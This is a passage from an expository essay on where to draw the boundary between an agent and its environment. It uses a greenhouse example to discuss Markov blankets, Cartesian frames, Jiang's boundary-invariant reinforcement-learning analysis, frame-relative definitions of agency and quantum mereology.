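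In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein go further and use Markov blankets to argue that the mind sometimes extends into the environment. Clark and David Chalmers invented the standard example, Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that the mind has nested boundaries at several scales, some of which can include items outside the body. They also say that their criteria don't beg the question of whether minds extend. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt this, because someone must first choose the model's variables, and a model without the notebook can't have a boundary that includes it.

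Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono use Otto to make a different objection. Otto's notebook becomes part of his mind, if it ever does, because he spends months learning to carry it, write in it and trust it. A living cell also builds its own membrane. In the free energy principle, however, the blanket is in place before the system infers anything. A blanket may therefore correctly describe the boundary that this activity produces without explaining how it formed.

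Nested blankets are easier to picture in biology. *The Markov blankets of life* describes "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", in which systems with blankets are made up of smaller systems with their own blankets. *A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces the single blanket around an organism with many partly overlapping ones, including some for metabolism, some for sensing and responding, and some for making new components. It warns against choosing blankets by the graph's structure alone, since a useful blanket should also correspond to an interface that matters to how the organism is organised.

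This extra condition matters because many things without agency also have boundaries. A pebble's surface may separate its inside from its outside very well, but the pebble does nothing to maintain that surface. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) try to build autonomy into the account of Markov blankets.

### Garrabrant and the one true factorisation

Work on Cartesian frames has moved in a similar direction. Garrabrant no longer expects to find a single underlying factorisation of the world, which *Boundaries vs Frames* describes as a major change of mind. If such a factorisation existed, every acceptable division into agent and environment would sort its factors into two groups, and people who chose different boundaries would only be grouping the same factors differently.

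The greenhouse is a small example in which no such factorisation exists. Its four combinations of weather and heater can be factorised into weather and heater, or into weather and comfort. A common refinement would need factors that can be grouped to give the weather, the heater and the comfort. But each factorisation already has two two-valued factors, and four states are too few for a third independent one. Neither factorisation can be split further, and they are different, so they have no common refinement.

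Describing the worlds in more detail wouldn't help. Even if we also recorded the humidity and the state of every seedling, the weather and the heater would still determine whether the greenhouse is comfortable, so the three could never all vary independently. Someone who thinks in terms of heating and someone who thinks in terms of comfort can therefore agree about every fact and still have no shared set of basic parts.

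Garrabrant still expects some frames to be more predictive or productive than others, but choosing between them requires reasons that a list of basic parts doesn't provide.

### Leakage and simplicity

The most obvious reason to prefer a boundary is that little information leaks through it. Low leakage lets us predict the inside without tracking the whole world, and because leakage can be measured, other people can check a claim about a boundary.

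As the only criterion, however, low leakage favours trivial boundaries. The greenhouse's controller and heater have a perfect blanket because the blanket contains every other variable, leaving nothing outside. Low leakage can also favour things that no one would call agents. In Pearson's simulation, patches without a spot needed a thinner boundary than the self-replicating spots did. The knee-jerk example shows that even an exact, minimal blanket can include an object outside the body, in this case the hammer.

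Another reason to choose a boundary is that it makes the behaviour of the whole system simple to describe. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for moving boundaries relies on this idea. Ramstead similarly proposes to compare models of boundaries by their evidence, the probability they give to the data. This method discourages contrived boundaries and can compare boundaries of very different shapes on the same data.

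Evidence can distinguish between two boundaries only if they lead to different predictions. Suppose three people agree on the greenhouse's graph and all its probabilities. One draws the boundary around the controller, another includes the reading, and the third includes the heater. All three assign the same probability to any record of the greenhouse, so no amount of data can support one boundary over the others. In Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, the boundary does affect the predictions, because it rules out direct links between inside and outside.

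Choosing the simplest model can also give the wrong boundary. If the heaters in ten separate greenhouses all follow the weather closely, a single variable describes them well, and the simplest model may treat them as one system. An earlier program merged solar panels for much the same reason. The choice of boundary also depends on the data. Bruineberg and colleagues note that brain scans record activity in small blocks of tissue, so a model based on them can't represent the firing of single neurons, even if the boundaries between neurons are real.

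### Stability, purpose and intervention

A boundary is more useful if it lasts, and more useful still if it survives a change of conditions. Xiang distinguishes the Markov blanket, which is the best set of predictors in one environment, from the "stable blanket", which is the best set across several environments and also works in new ones.

The greenhouse shows the difference. Someone is forecasting the controller's setting and receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the setting that occurred. They learned the probabilities from the original heater, which obeys the controller 90 per cent of the time. Now someone replaces it with a faulty heater that switches on and off at random. The average penalties, in bits, are:

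| Forecast based on | Original heater | Faulty heater |
|---|---|---|
| reading and heater | 0.258 | 0.826 |
| reading alone | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The reading and the heater form the controller's Markov blanket. With the original heater, they give a better forecast than the reading alone, but with the faulty heater their forecast is much worse. The reading alone forecasts equally well with either heater because the faulty heater doesn't change how the controller responds to the sensor. The most stable set of variables can therefore differ from the set with the least leakage.

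Choosing the most stable boundary can also mislead. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living systems differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. On this view, a stable Markov blanket isn't a feature of an organism. If we chose the boundary that changed least, we would prefer a pebble to a cell, and the greenhouse's glass to its controller. Nave's objection is stronger against boundaries made of fixed components than against one that follows a pattern through changing matter, as Beck and Ramstead's boundary follows a flame along a fuse.

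Other authors choose the boundary according to the question they want to answer. Hipólito and van Es use the example of a baseball outfielder. To explain how the outfielder catches a ball, we need to include the player, the ball and the field. To explain how the outfielder plays the game, we also need the other players and the score, and to explain the outfielder's weekly leisure we need much more. This approach has a lot in its favour, since we can't use any of the other criteria to decide which variables to measure in the first place.

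The danger is that the question may already assume a boundary. Someone who asks how Otto's brain retrieves an address has already put the notebook outside the system. People can also choose a question that suits them. Suppose the seedlings overheat in the greenhouse with two managers. The warm-weather manager could ask what the cold-weather manager might have done about it. In that frame, the warm-weather setting is part of the environment, so the overheating looks like bad luck.

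Finally, a boundary can reflect what people are able to change. Unplugging one of the greenhouse's twin sensors, for example, may show which one the controller uses, which records can't. Interventions can also make different criteria agree. According to Xiang, the Markov blanket converges to the stable blanket with enough interventions. In the greenhouse, setting the heater at random removes it from the controller's blanket and leaves only the reading.

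Yon and Corlett suggest that people and other animals may find their own boundaries in this way, by acting on the world to test what they can control. They cite evidence that people feel more in control when they believe a different action would have changed the outcome. There is also tentative evidence that people explore when judging their control, although the apparent exploration could just be noise in their decisions.

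But the available interventions depend on our tools as well as on the system. Suppose a visitor can operate only the greenhouse's main power switch. The switch turns off the sensor, the controller, the heater, the lamps and the water pump together, so the visitor might conclude that they form a single system. Someone who could unplug each device separately would find that the lamps and the pump have nothing to do with the heating.

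### A checklist

These criteria work best in a particular order, because no one can measure leakage before choosing variables, or choose variables sensibly without a question. To compare boundaries in the greenhouse, for example, one could take the following steps:

1. Write down the question and the kind of agent it concerns. If the question is whether a new program would keep the greenhouse comfortable, the agent must have more than one possible program.
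2. List the variables, the time step and the level of detail, and note what is missing. If nobody records the weather, for example, the heater's blanket changes.
3. Propose several boundaries before looking at the results. They could include the controller alone, the controller with the heater, and a random group of components for comparison.
4. Decide how much leakage is acceptable for this question, then measure it for each boundary. Set aside any boundary that leaves nothing outside, since its leakage is zero by definition.
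5. Intervene on one component at a time where possible, and check whether the effects pass through the proposed boundary.
6. Repeat the measurements in another season or with another heater, and note which boundaries still work.
7. If the remaining boundaries lead to different predictions, compare how simply they account for the data. If they lead to the same predictions, go back to the question and check whether it favours one of them.
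8. If more than one boundary is still acceptable, keep them all, and state which boundary each conclusion depends on.

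## What changes when the boundary is redrawn, and what does not

Someone who keeps several acceptable boundaries needs to know which conclusions depend on the choice between them.

### Records and facts observable in a frame

Suppose an automatic log stores the greenhouse's weather, sensor reading, controller setting, heater state and comfort every hour. These entries are measured records, meaning values that anyone can check. A fact is observable in the frame, by contrast, only if the agent has an option for every plan that depends on that fact. The weather stopped being observable in this sense when we moved it into the agent, and a controller with only one option could observe everything. Neither change would alter the log.

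The difference comes from the definitions. If the worlds are detailed enough to include the log, those in which the entry for noon is "cold" form a set S. Whether a world belongs to S depends only on that world and on S, but whether S is ensurable, controllable or observable also depends on the frame's lists of options and environment states. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a frame as a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, on top of a third-person set of possible worlds, and records belong to the third-person part.

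### Why predictions for records agree

People who agree on the greenhouse's probabilities make the same predictions wherever they draw the line, because the probability of each combination of values is a product:

P(weather) × P(reading | weather) × P(controller | reading) × P(heater | controller).

Drawing the boundary around the controller assigns the third factor to the agent and the other three to the environment. Drawing it around the controller and the heater assigns the last two factors to the agent. The product is the same either way, so the probability of any record, which is a sum of such products, is also the same.

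The two people describe the two sides differently, so in the terms of Baltieri and colleagues they have different agent and environment channels. If the agent is the controller alone, its action is a setting, and it chooses "heat" with probability 0.9 after reading "cold". If the agent includes the heater, its action is the heater's state, which is "on" with probability 0.82 after the same reading. The two joint processes cover different variables, but both come from the same distribution, so they assign the same probabilities to any variable they share.

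This argument works only if both descriptions are of the same model. Externalising and internalising meet this condition because they preserve the image. If a modeller gives a probability to every combination of the agent's choices and the environment's states, each world keeps its probability when a choice moves between agent and environment. Committing and assuming may not meet the condition, because they can delete worlds. For example, assuming that the greenhouse's sensor is always right rules out a tenth of the entries in the log.

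### When the descriptions are different models

Disagreements can arise when people choose different variables as well as different boundaries. Suppose a modeller leaves out the weather, draws the chain reading → controller → heater → comfort, and estimates the probabilities from the log. According to this model, the greenhouse is comfortable 75.6 per cent of the time when the heater is on, whatever the reading. The log disagrees:

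| Reading, with the heater on | Comfort predicted by the chain | Comfort in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 75.6% | 90% |
| "warm" | 75.6% | 10% |

The mistake arises because the weather affects both the reading and comfort, and the chain has no link to represent this. It has nothing to do with where the agent ends. If the modeller had started from the full model and added up its probabilities over both kinds of weather, the smaller model would have matched the log.

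Coarse descriptions can go wrong in a similar way. A heater might repeatedly spend one hour warming up, one hour running hot and one hour off, while its log records only "on" or "off" for each hour. Half of the "on" entries are followed by "on" and half by "off", so a modeller who uses only the latest entry gives "off" a probability of one half after any "on", even after two in a row, when the next entry is certain to be "off". The log is correct, but the modeller has wrongly assumed that its latest entry contains everything relevant about the past.

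Outlines drawn from the data are harder to deal with, because they determine what the variables mean. In Pearson's simulation of self-replicating spots, a different way of outlining the spots cut the partial correlation between interior and exterior to about a third of its size. The two outlines average over different pixels, so "interior" refers to a different quantity in each case, and both correlations can be correct. The concentration at each pixel is the same under both outlines. The correlations appear to conflict only if someone reports one for "the interior" without saying how they drew the outline.

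In Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, by contrast, the boundary affects the predictions, so it is part of a hypothesis that the data can count against.

### Seeing the heater on and setting it on

If an onlooker sees that the greenhouse's heater is on, the chance that the greenhouse is comfortable is 0.378 / 0.5 = 0.756, because the heater is on half the time and the greenhouse is comfortable with the heater on 37.8 per cent of the time. The chance is higher than one half because the heater being on is evidence of cold weather.

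Now suppose a visitor forces the heater on without checking the weather. The controller no longer affects the heater, so the factor P(heater | controller) drops out of the product, which leaves

P(weather) × P(reading | weather) × P(controller | reading).

The weather is still cold half the time, so the chance of comfort is 0.5. In Pearl's notation, P(comfort | on) = 0.756, while P(comfort | do(on)) = 0.5.

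A visitor who confused these two numbers would treat their own action as evidence about the weather. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which concerns programs that both predict sequences and act, calls this kind of mistake a delusion. It recommends that such a program treat its outputs as interventions and only its observations as ordinary evidence. The program can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the actions themselves. Likewise, the visitor learns nothing about the weather by forcing the heater on, but if the greenhouse is then comfortable, it must be cold outside.

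The mistake requires a hidden link between the action and the outcome. If someone already knows the reading is "cold", the chance of comfort is 0.9 whether they see the heater on or force it on, because only the reading connects the heater to the weather.

The causal model determines both probabilities, 0.756 and 0.5, wherever we draw the boundary. We can add the visitor to the model as a variable with the values "hands off", "forces on" and "forces off". The chance of comfort with the heater on is 0.756 when the visitor leaves the heater alone and 0.5 when the visitor forces it on. Both are now ordinary predictions that anyone could check in a log that included the visitor.

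The boundary does determine which variable counts as the agent's choice, and therefore which number the agent needs:

| Who is asking | What they see or choose | Chance of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| onlooker | sees the heater on | 0.756 |
| visitor at the heater | forces the heater on | 0.5 |
| programmer of the controller | "always heat" | 0.5 |
| programmer of the controller | "heat if the reading is 'cold'" | 0.82 |

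The last figure assumes that the controller follows its new program without error, while the sensor and the heater still fail a tenth of the time.

*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) treats interventions as part of what separates a subject from the world. It compares them to antibodies, which maintain the boundary between a body and foreign matter. A variable is an action if one can think of it as the result of an intervention, and the subject marks such events as its own. However, it is difficult for a subject to discover which events those are. The paper holds that a subject can classify a variable unambiguously only if none of the subject's hypotheses offers a competing explanation. For example, if the visitor presses the switch just as the controller turns the heater on, there are two explanations for the heat.

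### Best policies depend on the line

Which action is best also depends on the boundary, even if the log doesn't. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines this problem in reinforcement learning. The optimal value function Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, usually with later rewards weighted less.

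Jiang's main example is a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before choosing a move. The states are small images if the shrinking is part of the environment, and full-size images if it is part of the agent. The program plays the same way in both cases, but Q* is generally different, because the best possible player with full-size images could use details that the shrinking removes.

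The greenhouse's sensor can play the same role as the shrinking step. Suppose comfort is the reward and the agent chooses the controller's setting. If the sensor is part of the environment, the agent's rule has to respond to the reading. If the sensor is part of the agent, the environment's state is the weather itself, and the best rule on paper responds to that:

| Where the sensor belongs | Comfort under the best rule | Comfort under the existing controller |
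|---|---|---|
| environment | 0.82 | 0.756 |
| agent | 0.90 | 0.756 |

The existing controller falls short of the best rule by 0.064 when the boundary leaves the sensor outside the agent, and by 0.144 when the sensor is inside. The second shortfall is larger because it counts the sensor's errors as the agent's own failures, although no program for the controller could correct them.

Jiang lists the quantities that depend on where the boundary is drawn, including the optimal policy, its expected return and the value functions, even those of a fixed policy. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions doesn't depend on the boundary. One can estimate that return by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without specifying a boundary. The comfort rate of 0.756 is a return of this kind.

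Learning from an expert can fail if the expert and the learner have different boundaries. Jiang describes a game that ends with a reward of 0 or 1, where earlier moves determine the chance p of getting 1. One can redescribe the ending as a random choice between two situations that require different final moves. A learner who can't tell the situations apart still has to make p as high as possible. But an expert who can tell them apart always wins, whatever p is, so the expert may play the earlier moves in any way, and its demonstrations would be useless to the learner.

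### The same learner with two guarantees

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely contexts and one action, which earns 1 in context A and 0 in context B. The only prediction function available to the learner is the constant 0.5. This learner might as well face a single context in which the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

A standard guarantee for the average reward v of the learner's policy is

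v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the best possible average reward, and ε is the error from limited data. ε_approx is the average squared difference between Q* and the closest function the learner can represent. C depends on how well the data cover the possible actions, and is 1 here because there is only one. With unlimited data, ε is zero, which gives:

| | Two contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
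| Q* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | 0.25 | 0 |
| guaranteed average reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner has no choice to make, so it earns 0.5 on average either way. A guarantee of −0.5 is worthless when rewards are never negative. The example therefore shows that, given two descriptions of the same learner, a standard theorem can give a useful answer under one and a useless answer under the other. It doesn't show that drawing the line badly harms the learner.

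The example also helps explain why, in cases constructed by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, even unlimited data can't determine a value function's Bellman error. This error measures how far the function is from agreeing with the rewards and later values it should predict. In the example here, the constant function's mean squared Bellman error is 0.25 with two contexts and 0 with one. Jiang considers Sutton and Barto's result obvious once one sees that the error depends on the boundary, because naturally generated data don't determine a boundary.

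One can get around this by returning to exactly the same state and trying again, as is possible in a simulator. But then one has to decide what counts as the same state, which means drawing a boundary again, this time around what to reset. Restoring the computer's whole memory also restores its random number generator, so the same thing happens again. Repeating only the moves and the images can lead to a different result.

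### Jiang's condition

Jiang's solution is to state the theory in terms that don't refer to the boundary. The learner has a set F of candidate functions. For a given data point, each function in F produces a number, and this number is the same wherever one draws the line. According to Jiang's condition, an analysis is boundary-invariant if its assumptions and its definition of the optimal value use states and actions

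- only through the values of functions in F, and
- only in plain averages over data that the system could naturally produce.

The restrictions prevent us from reintroducing a choice of boundary unnoticed. If any function were allowed, we could pick one that is 1 in context A and 0 elsewhere, and so recover the average reward in A alone. Averaging over artificial data that always start in A would have the same effect. The restrictions also rule out the usual v*, because it is the return of the best policy for a particular boundary.

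In the example, Jiang replaces the requirement that F contain Q* with two weaker ones. First, some function in F must correctly predict the average reward for the relevant policies. The constant 0.5 does so in both descriptions. Second, the squared prediction error of any other function in F must exceed this function's by exactly the average squared distance between the two. This holds trivially because F has no other members. The guarantee is then 0.5 with either boundary.

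Jiang presents the condition as sufficient but not necessary for invariance, and concedes that it isn't perfectly rigorous. It is not meant to replace all analyses that depend on a boundary, which are often mathematically easier. The condition is useful for checking whether a theoretical result is about the learner or about one description of the learner.

### Is being an agent relative to a reference frame?

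If the best policy depends on the line, whether something is an agent at all may depend on it too. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about the four conditions for agency. A reference frame in this sense isn't a Cartesian frame, although a Cartesian frame could supply one of the commitments. For each condition, they claim that the answer depends on a choice:

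| Condition | What one has to choose | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an individual | a boundary | nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries |
| It is the source of its actions | a set of causal variables | in some cases, one plausible set reveals an agent and another doesn't |
| It has a goal | a standard for meaningful goals | for nearly all systems, the answer depends on an arbitrary standard |
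| It adapts | which changes in behaviour count | many systems are adaptive by one standard but not by another |

Their case for the second claim relies on a causal method for discovering agents by Kenton and colleagues, who say that its results depend on the choice of variables. For the third, they point out that any system can be described as pursuing some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. Mathematically, if every action earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal, so observed behaviour can't rule out that an agent's reward is always zero.

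The greenhouse illustrates the fourth claim. The controller adapts in the sense that its output changes when the reading changes, but not by a stricter standard that requires its rule for responding to the reading to change. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every policy counts as adaptive or not depending on the standard used.

These arguments are good reasons to think that several questions must be settled before calling something an agent. They don't show how often different choices would change whether it counts as one. Two of the claims are about "some" or "many" systems, and even where many boundaries are plausible, all of them might give the same answer. A person might count as an agent in every reasonable reference frame, a thermostat in some, and a pebble in none. To rule this out, one would need to say which reference frames are reasonable.

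Abel and colleagues leave that question open, and they don't define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove their main claim. They suggest that one might choose reference frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They also acknowledge that interventions can reveal more about a system's goals than its ordinary behaviour does. Both points imply that some choices are better than others, which is hard to reconcile with calling the commitments "arbitrary".

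### Relative doesn't have to mean arbitrary

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this view makes agency a property of a perspective, so that agency could "no longer serve as an objective feature of a system".

Their own proposal is to look at how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

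- Class I systems have no memory and pass information on without changing its kind.
- Class II systems can have memory and transform information, but always by the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, although being in this class isn't enough. An advantage of the proposal is that we can test it by examining a system's internal workings rather than its outward behaviour, which can mislead.

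But the classification also requires choosing a boundary. Suppose a gardener looks at the greenhouse's log every month and adjusts the controller's rule. If the system is the controller alone, something outside it changes the rule, so it isn't in Class III. If the system includes the gardener and the log, it changes its own rule in response to its past activity, so it is in Class III. Kagan and colleagues mention that fuzzy boundaries make agency harder to assess, especially when one system lies inside another. Their measure may be objective once someone has chosen the system, but the same is true of a measure that is relative to a reference frame, once someone has chosen the frame.

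The objection therefore treats facts that are relative to a choice as matters of opinion. Sprevak's example of average coffee consumption shows that they need not be. Likewise, "the controller can ensure comfort in the frame with a perfect sensor" is an objective statement about a system and a frame, and anyone can check it against the matrix. But whenever we say that the controller can ensure comfort, we have to specify the frame.

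*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agenthood relative to a chosen output, a coarse description of the system, two time horizons and a policy for maintaining the system. The system is an agent if it can stay within safe limits, if its coarse description remains stable, and if its actions can affect the output in time. The paper denies that this is an "arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only under the same choices. That is a fair defence of the comparisons, but it doesn't justify the choices. A heater can noticeably warm a greenhouse within an hour but not within a second, so the controller might pass the last test at the longer horizon and fail it at the shorter one. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on why we are asking.

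Kagan and colleagues' objection is stronger against the word "arbitrary" than against "relative". If two reference frames lead to opposite verdicts and nothing connects them, someone asking, for example, whether a system deserves moral consideration learns little from either. A rule for converting one verdict into the other would reduce this worry.

### What reference frames in physics provide

Physics has such rules. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that moves at 20 metres per second, the passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train and 21 relative to the ground. For everyday speeds, the rule is

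u′ = u − v,

where u is a velocity relative to the ground, v is the train's velocity, and u′ is the same object's velocity relative to the train. Someone on the train can use it to calculate every velocity that someone on the ground would measure, and the reverse. The rule also reveals what doesn't change. If two passengers walk at different speeds, the difference between their velocities is the same in both frames, because v cancels out.

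In special relativity, the rule is more complicated, and even the time between two events depends on the frame. Time and distance are still not arbitrary, since all observers in uniform motion agree on the quantity c²t² − x², where t is the time between the events, x is the distance between them and c is the speed of light.

Some operations on agents and environments are equally exact. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations, and an environment as a rule that does the same for observations. Swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The corresponding operation on a Cartesian frame swaps its rows and columns, and doing it twice returns the original frame. After one swap, the new agent can ensure a set of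 worlds if every entry in some column of the original matrix belongs to that set.

Moving a choice across the boundary is also reversible if the modeller keeps track of it. In f(x, y, z), the modeller can move y from the agent to the environment and back without losing anything. This is the theory's closest counterpart to a change of reference frame in physics. The function f and its image stay the same.

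The general operations don't have this property. Garrabrant and colleagues describe internalising as the inverse of externalising, but they also note that all four frame operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. An idempotent operation can't be reversible in general. Suppose T is such an operation, and some operation U undoes it for every frame C. Then

C = U(T(C)) = U(T(T(C))) = T(C),

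so T never changed anything in the first place. Changes of velocity behave differently, since switching twice to a frame that moves 20 metres per second faster adds up to 40, and an equal change in the opposite direction undoes each step.

In the greenhouse, externalising the weather gives the frame of a controller with a perfect sensor, whether we start from that same frame or from the one in which the agent also chooses the weather. We can't tell from the resulting matrix alone which frame we started from. Similarly, we can't tell from a single manager's matrix whether a colleague or chance determines the warm-weather setting.

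A result for one frame may still constrain another when the operations don't provide an exact conversion between them. In the greenhouse, for example, the larger agent can ensure anything a subagent can.

The operations also cover only part of what Abel and colleagues mean by a reference frame. They move the boundary, and the maps between coarse and fine worlds change the level of detail. Neither converts one standard for goals or adaptation into another, and Cartesian frames don't yet include probabilities. The comparison with physics therefore supports the idea that agency could be both relative and objective, but conversion rules like those in physics exist for only some of the choices that make up a reference frame.

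### What stays the same

| Quantity | Does it depend on the boundary? | Conditions or example |
|---|---|---|
| probability of a measured record | no | if both descriptions redescribe one model |
| dependence between two named variables, given a third | no | same variables and same probabilities |
| leakage | yes | a different boundary separates different variables |
| chance of comfort with the heater seen on, or set on | no | 0.756 and 0.5, from the causal model |
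| which of these two numbers the agent needs | yes | depends on what the agent chooses |
| image of a frame | no, if one externalises or internalises | committing and assuming can remove worlds |
| ensurable, controllable and observable sets | yes | one manager can't ensure comfort, but two together can |
| expected return of a fixed policy | no | 0.756 for the existing controller |
| optimal policy and its expected return | yes | 0.82 or 0.90, depending on where the sensor belongs |
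| Bellman error of a single function | yes | 0.25 or 0 in Jiang's example |
| whether a system counts as an agent | yes, for at least some systems | also depends on the standards for goals and adaptation |

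## The same question in quantum theory

To treat an atom as a system and the rest of the laboratory as its environment, a physicist has to write the space of all possible quantum states as a product of two smaller spaces. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and nothing about the space itself makes one preferable to another. The study of how to choose among them is called quantum mereology, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes.

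### States, observables and entanglement

The simplest quantum system is a qubit. Its state can be |0⟩, |1⟩ or a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² is the probability that a measurement gives 0 and |b|² is the probability that it gives 1. In general, a state is a vector of length 1 in a Hilbert space. The space for two qubits has four basic states, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩.

An observable is a measurable quantity represented by a matrix. The observable Z has the value +1 for |0⟩ and −1 for |1⟩. Another observable, X, has the value +1 for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and −1 for (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and its matrix swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The expected value of an observable A in the state ψ is ⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩, the average result of measuring A many times in that state.

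To divide a Hilbert space H into two parts is to write it as a tensor product, H = H₁ ⊗ H₂. Each state of the first part can be paired with each state of the second, but H also contains sums of such pairs. A state is entangled if it can't be written as a single pair. For example, consider

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

The product of two one-qubit states, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩, has coefficient ad for |01⟩ and bc for |10⟩. Both would have to be zero here, but then ac or bd would also be zero, and the product would lack a |00⟩ or |11⟩ term. When the state of the whole is known exactly, the usual measure of entanglement is the entropy of either part. Here each qubit by itself is equally likely to give 0 or 1, so the entanglement is one bit.

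A bare Hilbert space doesn't determine which states are entangled. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio explain in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (2025) that one can rotate any state into any other without changing the structure of the space. Physicists normally remove this freedom by specifying which matrices represent position, momentum or the separate qubits.

### Two qubits, divided in two ways

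The controlled-NOT operation flips the second bit if the first is 1. It turns |10⟩ into |11⟩ and |11⟩ into |10⟩, and leaves |00⟩ and |01⟩ unchanged. The new second bit is therefore 0 if the original bits agreed and 1 if they differed.

We can use this operation to relabel the states without doing anything to the qubits. Each basic state then has two labels: the first bit, and whether the bits agree. The entangled state above becomes

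(|0, agree⟩ + |1, agree⟩)/√2 = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 ⊗ |agree⟩,

which is a single pair, so its entanglement is zero. Other states gain entanglement. The state (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 is a single pair under the usual factoring, but it becomes (|0, agree⟩ + |1, differ⟩)/√2, which has one bit.

This is like dividing the greenhouse's states into weather and comfort instead of weather and heater. In both examples, choosing a different second variable changes what it means to act on the first alone. Changing the first bit without affecting whether the bits agree requires flipping both qubits, just as keeping the greenhouse comfortable when the weather changes requires switching the heater.

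The expected value of a fixed observable is the same under both factorings. Let U be the matrix that converts the old labels into the new ones, and U† its inverse. The state ψ becomes Uψ and the observable A becomes UAU†, so the expected value is

⟨Uψ|UAU†|Uψ⟩ = ⟨ψ|A|ψ⟩,

because each U cancels with a U†. For example, Z⊗Z multiplies the two qubits' Z values, and its expected value is 1 because the bits always agree. Under the new factoring, it is an observable of the second part alone, but its expected value is still 1.

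| For the state above | Usual factoring | Controlled-NOT factoring |
|---|---|---|
| entanglement | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| expected value of Z⊗Z on the original qubits | 1 | 1 |
| expected value of Z on "the second part" | 0 | 1 |

The last row is no exception, because "the second part" means something different in each column.

Liu and Sun, in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure*, show that this works much more generally. Any given state is unentangled under some factoring, provided the number of basic states isn't prime. A space with a prime number of basic states can't be factored into smaller parts.

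### Parts defined by what an experimenter can do

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, argue that the available interactions and measurements determine the parts. Suppose an experimenter's observables fall into several groups that meet three conditions:

1. The experimenter can control and measure the observables in each group.
2. Observables from different groups commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. One can then act on one part without disturbing the others.
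3. Together, the groups generate every observable of the whole system.

Zanardi and colleagues prove that such groups determine a tensor product with one factor for each group. Someone who can operate on each qubit separately gets the usual factoring. The controlled-NOT factoring comes from two different groups. One contains X⊗X and Z on the first qubit, and the other contains Z⊗Z and X on the second qubit.

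The second case also matters in practice. In some designs for quantum computers, controlling the interaction between two electron spins is easier than controlling either spin separately. An experimenter who can tune the interactions may be able to switch from one factoring to another.

Zanardi and colleagues illustrate this with four entangled two-qubit states, which all become unentangled under what is in effect the controlled-NOT factoring. They also say that states such as |00⟩ become entangled, but this is a mistake, since |00⟩ is still the product |0⟩ ⊗ |agree⟩.

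This approach makes entanglement depend on an experimenter's abilities, but not on their preferences. According to *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018), one can choose observables that give a known state any possible amount of entanglement, but entanglement is completely relative only for someone with complete control of the system. The answer therefore depends on the available tools, which is also a drawback of using interventions to find the greenhouse's boundary. The approach also can't be applied to the whole universe, because no experimenter is outside it.

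### Looking for nearly classical behaviour

In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) ask how to factor a Hilbert space without relying on an experimenter, given only an initial state and the Hamiltonian, the matrix that determines how states change over time. This question matters especially for the many-worlds interpretation, in which a state and a Hamiltonian are supposed to describe the world completely.

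They look for a system that behaves almost classically. Some of its states, called pointer states, should stay nearly unentangled with the environment. An observable such as position should also remain predictable, so that a system that starts in one place doesn't quickly spread over many.

Suppose the interaction between the two parts is λA⊗B, where A belongs to the system, B to the environment, and λ is the strength of the interaction. If the parts start out unentangled, their entanglement after a short time t is approximately

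2λ²t² × (variance of A) × (variance of B).

The measure of entanglement here is the linear entropy, which is easier to calculate than the entropy in bits. If A has a definite value, its variance is zero, so the formula gives no entanglement, however strong the interaction. States with a definite value of A are therefore good candidates for pointer states.

For each factoring, the algorithm searches for the observable that comes closest to playing A's role. It constructs test states in which this observable has a nearly definite value, and calculates how fast they become entangled and how fast the observable spreads out. The score is the larger of these two rates, averaged over the test states, and the algorithm selects the factoring with the lowest score. Carroll and Singh start from a Hamiltonian and an initial state, but the algorithm constructs its own states. It also requires the sizes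 of the two parts as input.

They tested it on two oscillators, such as weights on springs, whose positions affect each other. The familiar division, with one oscillator in each part, scored better than the random alternatives. But the test started from the familiar division and moved away from it, so it doesn't show that the algorithm could find this division unaided. They also restricted the test to divisions whose parts interact strongly. If the two oscillators are identical, they can be divided into their average position and the difference between their positions, which don't interact. This division would never produce any entanglement, but the restriction excludes it.

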